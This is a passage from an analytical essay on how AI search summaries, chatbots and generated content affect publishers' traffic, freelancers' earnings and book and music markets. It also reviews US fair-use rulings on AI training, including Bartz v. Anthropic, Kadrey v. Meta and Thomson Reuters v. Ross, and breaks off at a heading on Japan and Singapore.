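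About 42 per cent of searches triggered an Overview. On those searches, people who saw the Overview averaged 0.38 clicks per search to other websites, 38 per cent fewer than the 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. On searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups clicked at almost the same rate, which is good evidence that the Overviews caused the difference.

Most searches triggered no Overview, so the loss across all searches comes to about 15 per cent of clicks. People did not search more to make up for it, and they rated their searches about equally good with and without Overviews.

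Google has argued that the visits it still sends are of higher quality. In a later *ProMarket* article, which puts the fall in clicks at 39.8 per cent, Agarwal and Sen report finding no such improvement. People who clicked spent about as long on the sites they reached whether or not Google had shown them an Overview.

This loss of clicks comes from the AI answer, which Google writes from pages it retrieves. The experiment did not vary training. If Google paid every publisher for training but kept showing Overviews, publishers would still lose the same clicks.

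Opting out might not help much either, because the publisher's link would still appear below the Overview. Google can still write the summary from other sites that have rewritten the publisher's story, and a fee for each citation would then go to those sites. They would not get many visits, since links inside Overviews produced only about 8 per cent of clicks in the experiment.

### Wikipedia and the news

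*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) is an observational study of a much larger number of visits. Google made Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not bring them to the European Union until 2025. The study compares search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with search visits to the German and French versions of the same articles. By the end of 2024, the English articles had lost 5.45 per cent of their search visits relative to the German versions and 4.82 per cent relative to the French, a loss of about 100 million visits a month.

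Other papers still quote a loss of about 15 per cent from an earlier version of this study. The newer figure is an average over all readers of English Wikipedia, and only about 40 per cent of its traffic comes from the United States. If every lost visit was American, the loss would be 12 to 14 per cent of American visits, close to what Agarwal and Sen's experiment implies. The match may be partly coincidence, since Google brought Overviews to other English-speaking countries later in 2024. The study also cannot separate the effect of Overviews from that of anything else that changed faster for English speakers that year, such as their use of ChatGPT.

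A third study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), tracked people's ordinary browsing and found that users clicked on a result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an Overview and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. The study makes no causal claim, because Google may show Overviews for the kinds of questions that lead to fewer clicks anyway. But in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, when the extension hid the Overviews, searches that would have triggered one drew nearly as many clicks as other searches, which suggests that Overviews explain most of the gap.

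None of these studies gives a separate figure for news sites, which may lose less than sites that answer questions people ask year-round. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared on 13.7 per cent of them, far below the 42 per cent in the experiment, and even less often on politically sensitive topics. If Overviews cut clicks by 38 per cent on the searches where they appeared, the overall loss would be about 5 per cent. But Overviews appeared on 64.7 per cent of searches phrased as questions, so a news site that depends on explainers and health advice is more exposed than one that mainly covers the day's events.

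People also ask chatbots questions without using a search engine. Pearce's *Who really pays to produce information?* describes an audit in which the Canadian researchers Aengus Bridgman and Taylor Owen asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok about specific recent news articles, with web access turned on. In 54 to 81 per cent of cases, the answers covered enough of the reporting to stand in for the article. The answers named the newspaper in the text only 1 to 16 per cent of the time, although many carried a link. When the models answered from training data instead, they gave no source 82 per cent of the time.

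The audit shows that a chatbot's answer could replace an article, but it does not show how many of the chatbot's readers would otherwise have visited the newspaper. Some might otherwise never have heard of the story. The audit also found that the models covered paywalled articles almost as often as free ones, mostly because they found free versions of the same stories elsewhere.

### What publishers say they have lost

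Publishers often report much larger losses than the experiments found. Business Insider's search traffic fell 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025, and it cut 21 per cent of its staff, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. Xu and colleagues cite the music site Stereogum, which said it lost 70 per cent of its advertising revenue and blamed AI Overviews.

These cases probably exaggerate the typical effect, because publishers in trouble have more reason to talk about their traffic. Business Insider's decline is also measured from seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and two years before Overviews became standard, and Google changed how it ranks pages during that period. A survey by Digital Content Next, a trade body for large publishers, is more representative of its members. The typical publisher surveyed had 10 per cent fewer visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025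 than a year earlier, and twice as many publishers reported a fall as a rise. The 10 per cent figure includes visits lost for any reason, not only because of AI.

Traffic figures for other companies' sites are also uncertain, because they often come from firms that estimate visits from a sample of users. *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?* (2026) examines whether such estimates can support claims about causes. One often-quoted estimate is that 68 per cent of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website. This does not mean that AI stopped all those clicks, because about half of the searches that triggered no Overview in Agarwal and Sen's experiment also ended without a click.

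None of the click studies measured revenue, so lost income has to be estimated from lost clicks. In the nursing-home example, the newspaper lost 30 per cent of its 2 million visits, which cost it 12,000 dollars. If instead half of its visits came from Google and Overviews cut those by 15 per cent, it would lose 150,000 visits and 3,000 dollars. This estimate leaves out readers who asked a chatbot and never searched, and visitors who would have subscribed. Still, the measured effect of Overviews on a typical site seems to be considerably smaller than the 30 per cent in the example.

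A loss of 3,000 dollars on a 40,000-dollar investigation might not stop a healthy newspaper from doing it, but many newspapers were already struggling financially. OpenAI correctly argues that the industry's financial troubles predate ChatGPT. Newsroom jobs at American newspapers fell from about 71,000 in 2008 to about 31,000 in 2020, according to the Pew Research Center. AI can't have caused that decline, but an industry that has already cut more than half of its newspaper journalists has less room to absorb another loss.

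### Producers who keep or gain readers

OpenAI also points out that the *New York Times*'s business is "healthier than ever". A newspaper with millions of subscribers depends less on visitors from search engines. Its success is good evidence that AI has not made journalism unprofitable everywhere, but we can't infer much from it about a free local site with no subscribers.

Some sites may gain from AI answers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a study by Zhang and colleagues, who found that Reddit communities had more comments and more commenters after exposure to AI Overviews. Reddit rarely ranks at the top of ordinary results, but Overviews cite it often, which moved it up the page. However, Agarwal and Sen note that Reddit's shareholders have sued the company over traffic they think Overviews took from it.

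A newspaper can also offer AI answers on its own site. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a randomised test of AI answers that the *Washington Post* ran in its site search between 1 October and 7 November 2024. Of 37,561 readers, 10,922 saw an AI answer above the usual results, with links to up to five *Post* articles. The paper concludes that the AI search diversified readers' collective attention. A reader who is satisfied with the answer is still on the newspaper's site, where the newspaper can show an advertisement or offer a subscription.

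### Work that customers now get from AI

AI can also reduce the income of people whose pages it never fetches, because customers may use it to write or draw what they would previously have bought. The clearest measurements come from freelance platforms, which record every job.

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compared freelancers on Upwork before and after the release of ChatGPT. Writers and others in occupations exposed to AI got about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month than freelancers in less exposed occupations, and their monthly earnings fell by about 5 per cent. Highly rated freelancers fared no better than the rest. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found a bigger drop in job advertisements on a large platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing and coding jobs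 that AI could do had fallen by 21 per cent relative to those for jobs that depended on manual skills. After image generators arrived, advertisements for image work fell by 17 per cent.

The two results can both be true, because freelancers can find work elsewhere when fewer jobs are advertised. Both studies end in 2023, when AI was far worse at writing and drawing than it is now, so they may understate today's losses. But freelancers have since had time to learn the tools or change trades, which would reduce those losses.

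In these studies, AI output causes the losses, so a copywriter can lose jobs whether or not a developer trained on her work. As with the romance novelists, a fee for training would not reach many of the people who lost income.

*Generative AI and Creative Goods* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied an online image marketplace that began to accept AI-made work. The total number of images for sale rose steeply, while the number that people made without AI fell sharply. Buyers gained from the wider choice.

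### The book study that the authors withdrew

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this kind of competition among novels in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, which became evidence in the OpenAI litigation. They took a random sample of 14,419 self-published novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, ran the full text of each through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and matched the books to daily sales records from a large publisher. The table shows how the books divided.

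| AI text detected in the book | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25 per cent | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25 per cent | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with a lot of AI text therefore sell less than others on average, but by the second quarter of 2026 their share of sales had reached about 20 per cent. The best-selling one earned 643,000 dollars in a year.

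To show that these books hurt the rest, the study reports that the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. But the sample contains only books released since January 2023, which accounts for some of the fall. If one book comes out each quarter and earns $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every later one, average revenue per book starts at $100. By the fourth quarter, four books earn $160 between them, or $40 each, even though each new book does as well as the one before it.

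A second measurement avoids this problem by counting only what each book earned before release and in its first 90 days. On that measure, the average novel with no AI text earned less in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, where earnings rose by 35 per cent and where AI arrived last and was least common. One would expect this pattern if AI books were taking readers from other books.

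The evidence is also thin because it covers only eight genres, and readers' tastes change for many reasons. Earnings rose in 2024 before they fell, although the number of AI books grew throughout. The study also reports that human-written books hold fewer of the top 25 places in genres with more AI books, but this would happen even if the AI books only attracted new readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues say their comparisons show association, not causation, and acknowledge that readers may gain from cheaper and more varied books.

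The novelists suing OpenAI and Microsoft relied on this study, and Chakrabarty was one of their experts. The companies asked the judge to exclude the study, contending that the novelists' lawyers had paid for it. On 2 October 2026 the novelists gave notice that they would no longer rely on it. Four days later Judge Stein granted the motion "without opposition" (PayAuthors, *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report*, 2026). He also struck out a supplemental report by Michael Lasinski, another of the novelists' experts.

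OpenAI states as fact on its website that the novelists' lawyers funded the study and failed to disclose it. The novelists and the researchers denied this under oath, and the judge did not decide who was right. The order gives no reason for the withdrawal beyond the notice itself. It applies to the two class actions by authors and does not rule on any other evidence of market harm, so the newspapers' case is unaffected.

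The withdrawal therefore does not show that the figures are wrong. There are better reasons to be cautious about the study. For example, outsiders cannot check the sales data because the publisher that supplied them does not allow their release. Publishers also have an interest in the result.

### When training on the books matters

Neither the freelance studies nor the book study can show that training on a particular author's work caused that author's loss. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, who also co-wrote the book study, come closer in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). In their experiment, trained writers and AI models imitated the styles of 50 prize-winning authors in short passages, and readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. Expert readers strongly preferred the human writers when the models were given only instructions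 and examples, but preferred the AI when a model was trained further on an author's complete works.

In that experiment, training on the books made the difference, so a licence for fine-tuning on one author's works would target the right act. But the experiment measured preferences for short passages, which is quite different from choosing a novel to buy. It also tells us little about ordinary training, in which one author's books are a tiny part of the data.

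### Music that few people play

AI has greatly increased the supply of music but has so far taken little of the audience. The streaming service Deezer reported in October 2026, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. In 2025, up to 85 per cent of the streams of AI tracks were fraudulent, meaning that someone was generating fake plays to collect royalties. If that rate still held, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up less than half of one per cent of all streams.

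Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so AI music might get a larger share of streams on a service that promoted it. Novels with a lot of AI text still did far better relative to their number than AI music does on Deezer, making up a fifth of the titles in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample and about an eighth of the sales. Readers often choose a self-published romance by its genre and cover, while most music listeners probably return to artists they know. Amazon also did not tell readers which of the books contained AI text.

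Most streaming services divide a pool of money according to each track's share of streams, so a fake stream that the service fails to catch reduces what other musicians receive. The remedy is better fraud detection, because a training licence would not change the incentive to cheat.

### Whether people publish less

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet worry that producers will produce less, which a fall in visits or sales does not prove. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024), by Peukert and four colleagues, tests this most directly for training, and is the study behind the 21 per cent drop in Peukert's simulation. In 2020 the photography site Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 pictures for companies to use in developing AI. The study compared photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with those whose pictures were not. Photographers in the dataset left the site at a higher rate,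 and those who stayed uploaded new pictures much more slowly. Professionals and more successful photographers reacted more strongly than amateurs.

The cause here is the use of the pictures as training data. Lost income is unlikely to explain the reaction, because people who put pictures on Unsplash let others use them for free. The photographers may have objected to the use itself, or to the way the site decided on it. If so, asking them first might have kept more of them than a small payment would. We can't tell from the study whether the photographers took fewer pictures or posted them elsewhere. The comparison is also only fair if Unsplash did not choose people who were about to slow down anyway.

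Website owners have reacted by restricting access for machines. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined C4, a large public collection of web text that developers use for training. Within about a year, owners had posted instructions that put about 5 per cent of its text off limits to crawlers, and more than a quarter of the text from its most actively maintained sources. People can still read this text, so the public loses little directly, but developers who obey the instructions lose some of their best material.

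AI answers can also reduce contributions from people who were never paid. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about 25 per cent relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was hard to use (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms*, 2024). The decline extended beyond beginners' questions. When programmers get answers privately from a chatbot, those answers do not appear on the public web, where other programmers could read them and future models could be trained on them.

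*The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) also found a decline on Stack Overflow but none in Reddit's programming groups, perhaps because people go there partly to socialize. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a study which found that some popular Wikipedia articles lost readers after ChatGPT's release when their content resembled ChatGPT's output. There was weaker evidence that volunteers also edited those articles less.

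The supply of books, by contrast, has grown. Americans registered more than 3.5 million self-published titles in 2025, 38.7 per cent more than in 2024, according to trade figures that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite. AI helps some writers produce more. Of the 385 authors in their sample who kept using it after a first book with a lot of AI text, 287 increased their monthly output. Even with more books available, novelists who write without AI may find it harder to earn a living from their work.

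The argument for paying news publishers depends most on evidence that AI reduces the supply of news, but that evidence is especially weak. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) tracks publishers' traffic, hiring and blocking of AI crawlers from November 2022 to May 2024, when many large publishers were experimenting with blocks. The study ends just as AI Overviews became standard, so it cannot show how newsrooms responded to them. Business Insider's staff cuts suggest that losing visits can shrink a newsroom, although AI accounts for only some unknown part of its losses. Counting articles would not show whether supply has fallen, because a newspaper can publish as many as before while replacing its investigations with rewritten press releases.

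## What United States courts have decided about training

A newspaper is not entitled to a training fee just because it loses money to AI. American courts have not settled whether training requires permission, as Williams reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The judges in the three important cases decided so far disagree about what counts as harm to a copyright owner.

### How judges weigh fair use

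A company that copies a work without permission can claim fair use as a defense, but it must prove the claim. The judge weighs four factors together, without a formula. The first is the purpose of the copying, which favors the company if the use is transformative and counts against it if the company is selling much the same thing as the owner. The second is the kind of work, since copyright protects a novel more strongly than a factual report. The third is how much the company copied compared with what it needed, and the fourth is how the copying affects the work's market or value.

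AI training cases depend mostly on the purpose of the copying and the harm to the market, because developers usually copy whole works. Copyright owners claim three kinds of market harm: the AI product replaces the work, the owner loses training licence fees, or competing AI-generated works dilute the market.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers sued Anthropic in 2024. The company had downloaded more than 7 million books from pirate libraries. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It kept all the files in a central library and trained models on selections from it.

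In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, in San Francisco, ruled separately on each of Anthropic's uses of the books, an approach that Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) calls nuanced. He held that training was fair use because the models learned from the books to write something different. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work. He also allowed the scanning, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought and then destroyed. But he held that keeping the pirated library was not fair use, because each pirated book took the place of one Anthropic could have bought.

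Alsup rejected the other two kinds of market harm. He said the authors' complaint about competing books was like complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces more writers. He also held that copyright does not entitle authors to a market in training licences. Under this ruling, a developer that buys one copy of a book, even second-hand, can train on it without paying the author for a licence.

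### The 1.5 billion dollar settlement

The ruling on pirated books exposed Anthropic to huge damages. Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of other owners, and American law allows 750 to 150,000 dollars for each work that a company wilfully infringes. The 482,460 works that eventually qualified could have cost Anthropic between about 360 million and 72 billion dollars. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay 1.5 billion, or about 3,100 dollars a work before deducting lawyers' fees and costs.

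To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or its Amazon equivalent and had to be in one of two pirate collections that Anthropic downloaded. Its owner also needed to have registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. These conditions left out many foreign and self-published authors, who often don't register. The 482,460 books that qualified were far fewer than the 7 million Anthropic downloaded, though that total included duplicates.

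Authors and publishers of trade and university press books split the payment equally unless their contract says otherwise or they agree on different shares. Authors who own all the rights, including many self-published authors, keep the whole payment. Educational books have no fixed split because their contracts vary more. If a fifth of the fund went to fees and costs, a trade author with an equal split would get about $1,240 per book.

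Anthropic agreed to pay 300 million dollars when the court gave preliminary approval in September 2025, another 300 million on final approval, and 450 million plus interest in each of September 2026 and September 2027. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates final approval to July 2026, but the article is unreliable on another case, discussed below. If the date is right, 1.05 billion dollars was due by the end of September 2026. An administrator still has to resolve competing claims before paying each owner.

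Mills also calls the settlement a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. This is misleading, because Anthropic paid for pirating the books, and Alsup had already held the training lawful. The settlement gives other developers a strong reason to buy books but little reason to license them. It also covers only past conduct, so Anthropic bought no right to train on these books in the future. Owners can still sue over what Claude writes.

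The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning. Other judges may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, also in San Francisco, decided a lawsuit against Meta by thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman. Meta had considered spending up to 100 million dollars on licences, but instead downloaded the books from pirate libraries and trained its Llama models on them.

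Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative. He found that Llama did not replace the authors' books, because it would not reproduce more than 50 words of any of them, even when the authors' own expert tried to make it do so. Like Alsup, he refused to count lost licence fees as market harm, because he considered that argument circular.

Chhabria thought dilution was a much more promising argument, and that it would often defeat a developer's fair use defence. Earlier uses of copyrighted work, including Google's book search, could not produce millions of competing books. He rejected Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren because one person with a language model can generate countless works in a fraction of the time a writer needs. But the authors had barely raised dilution and had no evidence of it, so Meta won. He stressed that they had made the wrong arguments, and that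 he was not declaring Meta's conduct lawful in general.

Chhabria expected dilution to affect some works more than others. He thought AI could take many readers from ordinary romance and spy novels but few from Agatha Christie, though it might stop the next Christie from being noticed. He also suggested that a model able to report current events accurately could greatly harm newspapers. A newspaper relying on that remark would have to explain how much of the harm comes from competing expression, which copyright protects to some extent, and how much from facts.

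Proving dilution is harder than showing that sales fell. Suppose a romance novelist's sales fall by 20 per cent after AI novels appear, but would have fallen by 16 per cent if the developer had trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books. The unlicensed copying then accounts for only 4 percentage points of the loss.

The theory also has little legal weight so far. Meta won for lack of evidence, so Chhabria did not need to decide how a dilution claim would fare. His comments on the theory are dicta, which other courts need not follow. Sag adds that Chhabria wrote them "without the benefit of briefing", meaning that neither side had argued the point properly.

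Alsup and Chhabria also differ on piracy. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate wrong, while Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their purpose, which was training, and excused them on that record. Chhabria left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them. A developer with pirated books could therefore win before Chhabria and owe billions before Alsup. Each ruling rested on its own record, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) points out, and neither settles the question for other cases.

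### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

The first US appeals court to rule on AI training considered a product that does not generate text. Thomson Reuters runs Westlaw, a service lawyers use to find court judgments. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each judgment, with links to the matching passages. Ross built a competing service that took a lawyer's question in plain language and returned passages from judgments, which are in the public domain.

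Ross needed examples to teach its system which passages answered which questions. A contractor, LegalEase, produced about 25,000 memos, each with a question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". Its writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes, and most of the passages graded "great" were ones Westlaw had linked to the same headnote. Ross's expert found 2,830 questions that closely matched headnotes. The trial judge ruled that, for 2,243 of them, no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

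On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that those headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had not made fair use of them. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched to Ross.

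Ross argued that its customers never saw a headnote. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court thought this made little difference because Westlaw and Ross both used headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law. The court called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross had copied only a tiny share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court treated each one as a complete work. Ross could have written its questions from the ten million free judgments it already had.

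The court distinguished the cases in which judges had allowed companies to copy software, because those companies needed to copy the code to reach the parts that copyright does not protect. Ross had copied headnotes to save time, and the court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying."

### Did the court recognise a market for training data?

At the start of its opinion, the Third Circuit gives two reasons why Ross's use of Westlaw's headnotes was not fair. Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw, and it used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. That opening does not mention licences. Brinsa writes that the court found market harm because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. Mills instead reports that the court held training unfair wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That would be the most important ruling yet for anyone who wants to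 sell training licences, but it does not match the court's own account of its decision.

The confusion may come from the earlier ruling. In February 2025 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, found that Ross had harmed Thomson Reuters's market for legal AI training data, as Sag explained in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025). In its appeal brief, Thomson Reuters (2025) claimed harm to that market and to its licensing markets, and a loss of customers. The Third Circuit upheld Bibas's order, but an appeal court can uphold an order without adopting every reason for it. The Third Circuit's ruling is best read as a decision about a rival product that leaves the market for training data undecided.

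Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the appeals court made a point of saying this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in such cases soon. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026), published before the hearing, noted that headnotes are less creative than much of what other developers copied, and that Ross competed more directly with the copyright owner.

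The ruling may nevertheless help news publishers, whose stories AI systems can restate without using any protected words. Ross lost even though its answers contained nothing that Thomson Reuters owned, because it had copied protected headnotes to build a product that did the same job. A newspaper can argue that an AI system copies its articles for the same purpose they serve, which is to tell readers the news.

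An AI developer could reasonably reply that Ross had free judgments to work from, whereas a system that reports this morning's facts may have to copy someone's article to get them. That looks more like the software cases, in which copying was the way to reach unprotected material. A chatbot also does much that newspapers don't, such as writing code and planning holidays, so its purpose overlaps with a newspaper's only some of the time. This reply is weaker for a feature that summarises the day's news, because it does little else.

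Courts outside Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the U.S. Virgin Islands don't have to follow the Third Circuit. The biggest generative AI cases are in New York and California, which belong to other circuits.

### The OpenAI litigation

The case that matters most to journalists is before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, where a judicial panel combined a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft in April 2025. The news plaintiffs include the *New York Times*, the *Daily News*, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis. They say the companies took 10.8 million articles.

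In October 2025, Stein refused to dismiss the authors' claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringe their copyrights, according to Banner Witcoff's *Authors' Copyright Battle Against OpenAI Survives Motion to Dismiss*. The authors can therefore sue over outputs as well as training. Stein thought a jury could find one output, a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones*, too similar to the novel. The decision may help novelists more than newspapers, because a summary of a news report can consist entirely of facts, which copyright doesn't protect.

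On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and the news organisations each asked Stein for summary judgment, which means deciding central questions without a trial. He can grant it only where the important facts are not in dispute. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that both sides blacked out much of their strongest material in the public versions, including traffic figures and revenue comparisons.

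The two sides also measure different things. OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions of the publishers' articles in 20 million ChatGPT conversations. If that rate held, a service with a billion conversations a day would produce about 1,200 reproductions a day, which is a small share but not a trivial number. The publishers' figure of 10.8 million counts articles copied for the companies' use, whether or not any reader saw the words. Neither number measures how often an AI answer replaced a visit to a publisher's site.

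In their brief of 23 October, the publishers argue that neither training nor retrieval is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They also deny giving an implied licence, which is permission that a court infers from how an owner behaves. This matters to other publishers because nearly all of them have let search engines copy their pages. If a court inferred permission for AI answers from that, publishers might lose on retrieval before the judge reached fair use. They would then need to object clearly, perhaps through instructions to crawlers.

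OpenAI filed its own opposition that day, defending training on articles on much the same grounds as training on novels, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

### Why New York may treat licence fees differently

Stein does not have to follow Alsup and Chhabria on lost licence fees, but he is bound by the Second Circuit, the federal appeal court for New York. That court has twice given weight to similar losses. In 1994 it ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists photocopied journal articles for their files. Publishers already sold permission to photocopy through a clearing house, so the court counted the lost fees against Texaco. The New York test for licensing markets comes from that case.

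In 2018 the same court ruled against TVEyes, a service that recorded television broadcasts and let paying clients search them and watch ten-minute clips. The court accepted that the search function was somewhat transformative, but held that TVEyes had deprived Fox News of licensing income. The case is probably the closest precedent for an AI system that fetches news articles, although TVEyes played Fox's own footage and a chatbot usually rewrites what it finds.

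The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues in its brief for the plaintiffs that Stein should not follow *Bartz* or *Kadrey*. It relies on the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling about Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince, which Warhol based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Court held that licensing the portrait to a magazine served much the same purpose as licensing the photograph, so a new style did not excuse the copying. The Copyright Alliance infers that a transformative purpose does not decide a case by itself.

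These precedents make New York a better place than California for copyright owners to argue that they lost licensing fees, but they are harder to apply to training. Texaco's scientists read the articles and TVEyes's clients watched the clips, while no reader sees the copies that developers make for training. OpenAI can also rely on the Google Books ruling from the same appeals court.

By early November, OpenAI had quoted 20 outside filings in its support, including the Justice Department's statement (Rijo, 2026). As of 11 November, Stein had accepted the 56 outside briefs but had not ruled, according to Hendrix. Either side could appeal an eventual ruling.

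### Music, images and other books

A federal court in California had scheduled arguments for 15 July 2026 in Concord and other music publishers' case against Anthropic over song lyrics, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). Judge Charles Breyer set a hearing for 30 October in a dispute over the language models of MosaicML, which Databricks bought, according to EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026). Early in the year, Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) predicted requests for rulings in cases against Google, the image company Stability AI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

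In late 2025 Universal Music settled with the AI music service Udio, and Warner Music settled with both Udio and its rival Suno. All three settlements included licences for new products. Song generators sell music to the same audience as the labels, so their makers had more reason than the makers of general chatbots to fear a ruling like the one against Ross.

### What each ruling would do to the price

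Suppose a developer would gain 3 million dollars from using a newspaper's current stories in its answers. It would gain nothing from training on the newspaper's archive, because other text would work just as well. But the newspaper is suing over past training, and the developer thinks it has a one in three chance of losing the case and 30 million dollars. It would pay up to 13 million dollars for a deal that includes the stories and ends the lawsuit, 3 million for the stories and 10 million to avoid the risk of losing.

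The developer would pay at most 3 million if the courts then held that training was fair use, and up to 33 million if they held that it was not. In this example the price depends far more on the legal question than on the journalism, so deals signed before a ruling are a poor guide to prices after one.

Stein and the appeal courts have more than two possible outcomes to choose from, and they would help different producers:

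| Ruling | What developers would need | Who would gain most | Who would gain little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and retrieval are both fair use | Lawful access to the material | Publishers with paywalls or exclusive data | Free news sites and most novelists |
| Training is fair use, but pirating the copies is not | One lawful copy of each work | Owners of registered books, through a single payment | People whose work is free online |
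| Training is fair use, but retrieval is not | Permission for the pages they fetch | News publishers | Novelists and illustrators |
| Training is unfair because owners lose licence fees | Licences wherever a market exists | Record labels and large publishers | Bloggers and others without a licensing market |
| Training is unfair because AI dilutes the market | Licences for the kinds of work that owners can show AI has harmed | Genre novelists, if they can find the evidence | Famous authors, and owners without sales data |
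| Stein leaves the main questions to a jury | Settlements with owners who sue | Owners who can afford a lawsuit | Everyone else |

A ruling that retrieval is not fair use would help the supply of news most, because payment for retrieval, unlike payment for an archive, could grow with each new story.

Copyright owners who won on training might still be unable to stop developers from using their work. Since a 2006 Supreme Court decision involving eBay, judges have had to consider whether money would be an adequate remedy before ordering a company to stop infringing. If Stein awarded damages but let OpenAI keep its models, developers could keep training and pay later at a price set by a court. That would be much like a statutory licence, except that each owner would have to sue to get paid.

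The amount would also depend on how a court counts the works. At the statutory minimum of 750 dollars a work, 10.8 million registered articles would come to 8.1 billion dollars. But American law treats the parts of a compilation as one work when it sets these damages, and a court might apply that rule to a day's newspaper. With 150 articles in each issue, there would be 72,000 works, and the minimum would fall to 54 million dollars. The lower figure would give the *Times* little leverage to get a generous licence from a company of OpenAI's size.

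Publishers that have not sued are also running out of time. A copyright owner generally has three years to sue, and most courts count from when the owner discovered the copying or should have. The *Times* filed its widely reported suit in December 2023. A small paper that believed OpenAI had copied its archive too, but waited to see who won, may soon be unable to sue over the older models. It could still sue over copies that a developer makes for new models.

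## What other legal systems have chosen

American judges have to apply a general rule, fair use, to decide whether a developer may train on published work. Other governments have written or proposed rules specifically for this. Those rules differ most in what happens when a copyright owner does nothing.

| Starting rule | Where | If the owner does nothing | If the owner objects | What the owner can sell for training |
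|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | Japan, Singapore | Developers may train | Developers may still train | Access to work behind a paywall |
| Use unless reserved | European Union | Developers may train | Developers need a licence | Permission, after objecting |
| Use only with permission | Britain, Australia | Developers need a licence | Developers need a licence | Permission, if the training happens in that country |
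| Use with compulsory payment | India, as proposed | Developers may train and must pay | Developers may train and must pay | Access, since the law sets the price of permission |

Under the European rule, owners who object compete with owners who don't. If 1,000 local newspapers have equally useful archives and 400 of them object, a developer can train on the other 600 without paying. It will pay the 400 only for what their archives add. Under a permission rule, all 1,000 could charge, but a developer that needed only some of the archives could still make the newspapers compete on price.

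### Free use in Japan and Singapore

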